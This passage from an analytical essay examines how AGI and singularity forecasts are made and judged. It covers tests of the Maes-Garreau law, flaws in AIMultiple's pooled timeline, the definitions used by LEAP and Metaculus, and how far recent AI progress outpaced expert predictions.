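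They also distinguished grind, which takes money and effort, from insight, which takes a new idea. Project managers can estimate grind fairly well, but mathematicians seldom try to say when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture. If more computing power and data are enough to produce AGI, forecasters can at least extrapolate the grind. But 76% of 475 respondents to a 2025 AAAI survey thought that scaling up current approaches would be unlikely to lead to AGI, according to Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, AIMultiple's running summary of forecasts.

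### Do people expect it just before they die?

A popular explanation for bad forecasts is that people choose dates for the singularity that they will live to see. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), noticed that colleagues who predicted mind uploading tended to expect it when they would be about seventy. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine generalized her observation into the Maes-Garreau law, named after her and the writer Joel Garreau. According to this law, people predict that exciting future technologies will arrive at the latest date still within their own lifetimes.

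Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 of the dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around each person's expected death, about 17% would have fallen in that ten-year window by chance, so 22% is little evidence for the law.

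A second test of the law is whether older people predict much shorter times to AI. If the law held, a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old who both expect to live to 80 would predict AI in 50 and 20 years respectively. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted time, which is practically zero, and concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI.

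These tests count against the strict claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, but they do not rule out the looser claim that people prefer dates they will live to see. For example, a 40-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years expects to be alive for it, but that prediction would count against the strict claim.

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala mentioned that researchers may choose such a date because it makes their work seem relevant now but is too far off for anyone to refute during their careers. People might also choose it out of habit, or because they believe it.

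Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions are no different from those of non-experts, is based on a mistake. Grace found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, for example by using a model or relying on expert authority, but they thought it recorded who was an expert. As a result, Good, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. The mistake does not affect the lifetime test or the total of 34, because neither depends on that column.

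### AIMultiple's single timeline

To compare 95 predictions, Armstrong had to reduce each to one year. He took the middle of any range, and if someone had predicted a date only for superintelligence, he used that date for human-level AI. Because he described these rules and published the data, Grace could find the error. AIMultiple has combined far more material in an article first published in 2017 and updated since.

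In the November 2026 version, Dilmegani draws on 18 individuals, about 3,900 forecasts from prediction websites, and 11 surveys with more than 6,000 participants.

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Emerj, published 2019 | Computer intelligence surpasses human intelligence | 45% of respondents say before 2060 |
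| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, 2026 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks of an average human | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Kalshi, a prediction market, August 2026 | OpenAI achieves AGI | 45% chance by 2030 |
| Metaculus, August 2026 | AI passes a long Turing test against informed judges | 2029 |

The answers refer to different events and use different kinds of numbers. Emerj's 45% is a share of respondents, while Kalshi's figure is a probability. Legg's forecast of minimal AGI in 2028 and the AI Impacts respondents' median of 2047 can both be right, because the later date is for machines that beat people at every task. Dilmegani nevertheless writes that AGI and superintelligence "describe the same event" as the singularity, although the same article defines superintelligence as a stage beyond AGI.

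For the chart, AIMultiple took separate weighted averages for surveys, individuals and prediction markets, but it does not explain the weights. In August 2026, about 1,800 people on Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in 2028, 180 expected the Turing test in 2029, and 1,900 expected the first general AI system in 2033. On another site, Manifold, 1,100 people expected AI to pass a Turing test in 2034. If the weights are numbers of participants, the average is about 2031, which is not the expected date of any of these events. If another 1,800 people joined the first question and agreed on 2028, the average would move almost a year earlier, even though nobody had changed their forecast.

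The article's short answer to the question of when AGI or the singularity will arrive has changed much more than the surveys behind it.

| Version | Predictions | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 1,700 | before the end of the century |
| May 2025 | 8,590 | around 2040, according to researchers |
| February 2026 | 9,800 | 2040s for researchers, around the 2030s for forecasting communities, a few years for entrepreneurs |
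| November 2026 | 10,000 | late 2020s to early 2030s |

Dilmegani still reported the three groups separately in February 2026, but gave a single range in November. That range agrees with the markets and entrepreneurs but not with the surveys, whose participants supplied more than half of the 10,000 predictions. Dilmegani writes that most of the surveys give a 50% chance "between 2047 and 2061". A reader who compared only the short answers would conclude that expert opinion had moved by more than a decade within the year.

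Some of the inputs are also wrong. In the 2024 version, AIMultiple wrote that a majority in every survey expected the singularity before 2060, but gave Emerj's figure as 45%. It also listed the MIT computer scientist Patrick Winston as predicting 2040. A reader pointed out that Winston had said, half joking, that he would answer 20 years only "with a knife at my throat". AIMultiple agreed that it should have read the source more carefully, but it still lists his prediction as 2040.

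A more serious error makes an old forecast look current. Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters, met in January 2023, before the release of GPT-4, to estimate when an AI could pass a Turing test with judges trying in good faith to unmask it. Dilmegani seems to have dated that forecast to January 2026, listing it as a 50% chance of AGI by 2041.

Journalists simplified the material further. The Popular Mechanics story about the 8,590 predictions circulated in September 2025 as *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2025). The six-month figure came from one person, the chief executive of Anthropic. According to the story, most respondents expected AGI, a different milestone from the singularity, within the next half-century. By January 2026 the headline was *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 3 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2026).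 Six months from September 2025 is March 2026, and three months from January 2026 is April 2026, so the editors seem to have been counting down to the same forecast.

The story was based on the May 2025 version of Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, which gave around 2040 as the researchers' date, so the headline's error was not AIMultiple's. But a title that counts thousands of "predictions" makes it easy for readers to think that thousands of people made the most striking one.

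Pooling can be useful because when several people independently estimate the same quantity, their errors partly cancel, and the average is often better than most of the individual estimates. AIMultiple offers the 274 data points behind its charts and tables for download, so others could draw a separate line for each definition and exclude predictions made as jokes.

### Forecasts with a stated test

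A forecast is easier to judge if the organisers decide in advance what would count as success. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) does this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records of predicting world events. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included 205 experts, 52 superforecasters and 601 members of the public.

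The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The baseline is human performance in 2025, so it stays fixed as people learn to work with AI.

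The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts look too confident. If there is an 80% chance that it happens at all, and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. To reach 50% overall, the conditional probability must be 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median would fall in the late 2050s. This rough calculation corrects for the same kind of omission as leaving out "never" answers.

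The Metaculus forecast is about 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts'. In late July 2026, the Metaculus list of questions showed October 2032 for the first general AI system, and Dilmegani gives the August forecast as 2033. The gap has several likely causes.

One weakness is how the surveys define AGI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of such forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, criticizes Metaculus's definition as both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system that could do most office work might fail to qualify. But it doesn't require long projects or new scientific insights, so a system could also qualify without being able to do most remote jobs. LEAP's definition doesn't require a robot body, but the system must beat excellent professionals in every office occupation at a reasonable price.

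The respondents also differ. 80,000 Hours thinks that Metaculus attracts forecasters who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters used the Metaculus definition and put the chance of AGI by 2048 at 25%, so the definition alone does not produce early dates. But they answered before the release of ChatGPT, which led many people to predict earlier dates.

The two organisations also settle the question differently. LEAP's question depends on whether a majority of its panel agrees that a machine qualifies, and experts might take years to accept that. The answer is therefore partly a forecast of the panel's opinion, which readers could easily mistake for a forecast about the machine. FRI has revised an earlier LEAP report because of an error involving this kind of framing, according to the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

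Stating how a forecast will be tested lets people find out sooner when forecasters are wrong, though it does not make the forecast accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. After AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that the superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. Unlike Watson's win on *Jeopardy!*, this result is considerable evidence about the forecasters, because someone who gave it a 50% chance would have rated it almost 22 times as likely as the superforecasters did.

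AI progress again outpaced the experts' forecasts in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given success rate. The record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth wave opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record had therefore already risen by about 84% of the increase that the experts expected by December.

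These misses give some reason to think that the experts' AGI date is too late. But AI could keep improving at mathematics problems and programming tasks, which have clear right answers, without matching people at office work, much of which does not. Michie's respondents also erred in the other direction. Together, the errors are a stronger reason to widen the range of dates than to move the median by any particular number of years.

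The METR questions also make experts and the public easier to compare than most earlier surveys did, because both groups answered them. Asked when a model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success, the median expert named 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The public was more cautious than the experts, as in the Swedish comparison.

### What polls do measure

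A poll can show what people believe even if their beliefs are poor guides to the future. Those beliefs still matter because researchers choose projects and governments make plans partly based on them. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people disagree about AGI's prospects mainly because they hold different views of how technology changes. Some expect exponential progress to continue as one technology replaces another, while others expect it to level off, and knowing more about today's models doesn't settle which is right. Fisher and Severini analyzed published arguments and did not conduct a survey, but their account would explain why researchers who attend the same conferences can give dates decades apart.

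Polls can also measure disagreement and individual uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed roughly half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

Polls are most useful when the same people answer the same question again. In its first and eighth waves, about nine months apart, LEAP asked respondents to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is an event comparable to the rise of humans. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A new definition or sample can't explain these rises. Individually, 74% stayed within one level of their first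 answer, and 11% lowered it by more than one level. In the eighth wave, the experts gave an average chance of 11% to level 10, the level closest to a singularity.

Even when opinion really changes, the new forecasts may not be more accurate. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks the public forecasts of named people. They generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 only one person did, and the dates generally moved later. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. Whether a survey of these people showed dates moving earlier or later would therefore have depended on when it was run.
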